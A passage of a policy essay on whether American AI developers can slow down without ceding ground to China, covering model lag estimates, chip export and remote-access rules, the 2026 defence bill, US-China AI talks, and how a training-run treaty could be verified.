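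The first two lags differ more than one might expect, given that many of the strongest open-weight models in 2025 were Chinese. The difference presumably comes from the periods covered and from how Epoch decided that one model had matched another. None of the estimates covers models released in the rest of 2026.

All of them also rely on public releases and benchmarks. A developer that has copied a leader's answers may score better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work, which makes the gap look too small. A leader that keeps its best model in-house for four months is four months further ahead than the release dates suggest. The second error will grow if American companies keep delaying releases.

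A seven-month gap can be large because progress has been fast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about 30% as long as the leading model can.

The leading American developers are usually closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, and the leader has changed many times. If Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its lead over OpenAI in perhaps weeks, while a pause by every American developer would use up the country's lead over China in perhaps seven months. The displacement argument, that rivals will take the place of whoever is restrained, is therefore much stronger against one company's pledge than against a national law.

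### Which governments can reach which developers

| Government | Developers it can reach | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI | A clear power to suspend training exists only in bills |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese developers | Nobody abroad can make it act |
| European Union | Any developer that sells in Europe | A developer can leave the market or keep a model for its own use |
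| Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan | Any developer that needs new advanced chips | Chips already installed keep working |
| Malaysia, Singapore and other hosts of data centres | Foreign developers that rent chips there | Customers can move elsewhere |

The EU can't stop a training run in California, and the American government can't inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. States that host chip industry suppliers have less direct power over developers, but they may be able to affect more of them. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make machines that chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most AI chips.

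*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain for AI chips with the one for nuclear technology. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers. A few governments acting together could therefore limit how many advanced chips any country receives, but they could do little about a developer that already has enough chips or finds a way to need fewer.

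### Chip controls as a way to slow rivals

Export controls work directly against the second premise. If the United States can slow Chinese developers, American developers can slow down too without falling behind, though the controls won't make them do so.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it loosened the rules in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that the bureau would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review. The rule requires the exporter to certify that American buyers have enough chips and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security, and it requires an independent laboratory in the United States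 to test the chips.

Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. They cite records that a House committee chairman released. Tencent could use these 150,000 chips to perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in less than three weeks if they were all about as fast as an H200 and it used 40% of their capacity. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The looser policy therefore seems to have done little for Chinese developers so far.

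Renting was probably more useful to them. Until November, companies headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them legally in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

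A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

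The limit is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the same assumptions about speed and use, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A customer could spread its work across data centres, but it would need more than 40 to finish within 90 days, and the rule counts centres that share work as one. The limit is strict as written, but enforcing it will be harder because exporters must find out who ultimately owns their customers' customers.

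The rule may have a stronger legal basis than the Fable 5 order, because it controls what happens to the chips and doesn't treat a model's answer as an export. However, the department also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, even though some data centres did so openly.

### The defence bill

Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. Nvidia lobbied successfully against such bills in 2025.

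Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to put three of these measures into the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December.

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation beyond the H200, and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote use. (Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban.)
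- The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to carry a tracking mechanism, so that officials could tell if they reached China.
- The Match Act would give allies time to negotiate over restrictions on chipmaking tools, after which Washington would impose its own on foreign companies such as ASML.

The three measures were not yet law in early December. Negotiators still had to publish the final text, and both chambers had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one will probably pass, but the House passed its version in July by only 219 votes to 206.

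The main argument against the controls is that they help China build its own chip industry. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument the bills' supporters still have to answer. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei has the market to itself and can use the revenue to improve its chips. The Match Act partly answers this, since Huawei can't easily produce better chips without better machines. But the more effective the controls are in the first few years, the more China has to gain from replacing every foreign supplier.

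### Talks with China

Export controls can also make it harder to persuade China to slow down voluntarily. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same week the November rule appeared, days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that suspension was due to expire later that month.

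The two governments have at least started talking. At the White House in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Washington calls it, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the White House account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

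A warning channel could be useful even if neither side slows down. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into American power companies, a quick call might keep Washington from treating it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

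The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training. Even Amodei, who wants democracies to coordinate with China where they can verify compliance, calls the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

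### What verification would require

A mutual slowdown would work only if each side could tell whether the other was cheating. Inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were being used for. They would also need a way to find undeclared chips.

Belfield proposes a registry that gives each chip a unique number and follows it from the factory, with random audits of data centres. To check whether a chip is busy, an auditor could send it a cryptographic puzzle. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be working on a training run that nobody has reported. The auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which matters to companies and armies with secrets to protect. Countries would have a reason to join because only those that accepted inspections could import advanced chips. (If the United States bans those sales anyway, it has less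 to offer China in return.)

Random checks work well for declared chips. If a country secretly uses 3% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who tests 100 chips at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. A training run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips of the H200's class. If a country had a million such chips, a registry that missed just over 3% of them would miss enough for a secret run. A frontier run would be much harder to hide, because GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and a data centre of that size needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. Verification under a treaty could therefore become fairly reliable for large runs before it did for small ones. Small runs would gradually become more dangerous as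 algorithms improved.

Some of the equipment would also be useful for export controls. Nvidia and other companies once told officials that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking software. But a government that controls a data centre can keep inspectors out or tamper with the machines more easily than an ordinary smuggler can.

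Stopping new training runs might not be enough, because each side could use its existing models to design better ones. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and found commercial technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Other parties to a treaty might be able to confirm that China was not training a giant model, but not whether it was using a million copies of an older model to research a successor.

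Rivals have solved hard verification problems before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. But missiles are easier to count than training runs. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a more discouraging example, because it had no inspections and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

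### Whether to go first

People who want a company or country to slow down alone can point out that doing so immediately makes its own accidents less likely. It can also share its safety research with rivals, who may use it even if they never pause. Slowing down first makes an offer of mutual restraint more credible. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning such tests.

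Critics of unilateral restraint can cite the Soviet moratorium of 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all nuclear testing, the United States kept going, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Kennedy's 1963 offer to refrain from atmospheric tests came after years of negotiation, when a treaty was close to agreement and both sides could detect such tests from abroad. A developer that pauses today has no treaty close to agreement and can't easily see what its rivals are doing. If it pauses long enough to fall behind, it may also lose its influence over what other companies do and the revenue that pays for its safety research.

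A short pause by a leading company is therefore easier to defend than a long one. A conditional pause may be even better, such as an offer to stop for three months and extend the pause by six more if two named rivals join. The company would gain some safety from the first three months even if both rivals refused, and any refusal would be public.

Anthropic's delay, which is due to last until at least January, will provide some evidence about how rivals respond. The second premise will look doubtful if OpenAI and Google have delayed their own runs by the spring, and stronger if they have brought runs forward. Anthropic could also publish the safety work that its reassigned staff do during the delay and ask in six months which rivals have used it.

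Chinese developers offer another test, because they have less to copy now that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models. If copying matters a great deal, their lag on private tests, which they can't have trained on, should grow during 2027. However, the November chip rule, which began in the same month as Anthropic's change, could also increase the lag. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by comparing developers that relied on rented chips abroad with those that had enough of their own.
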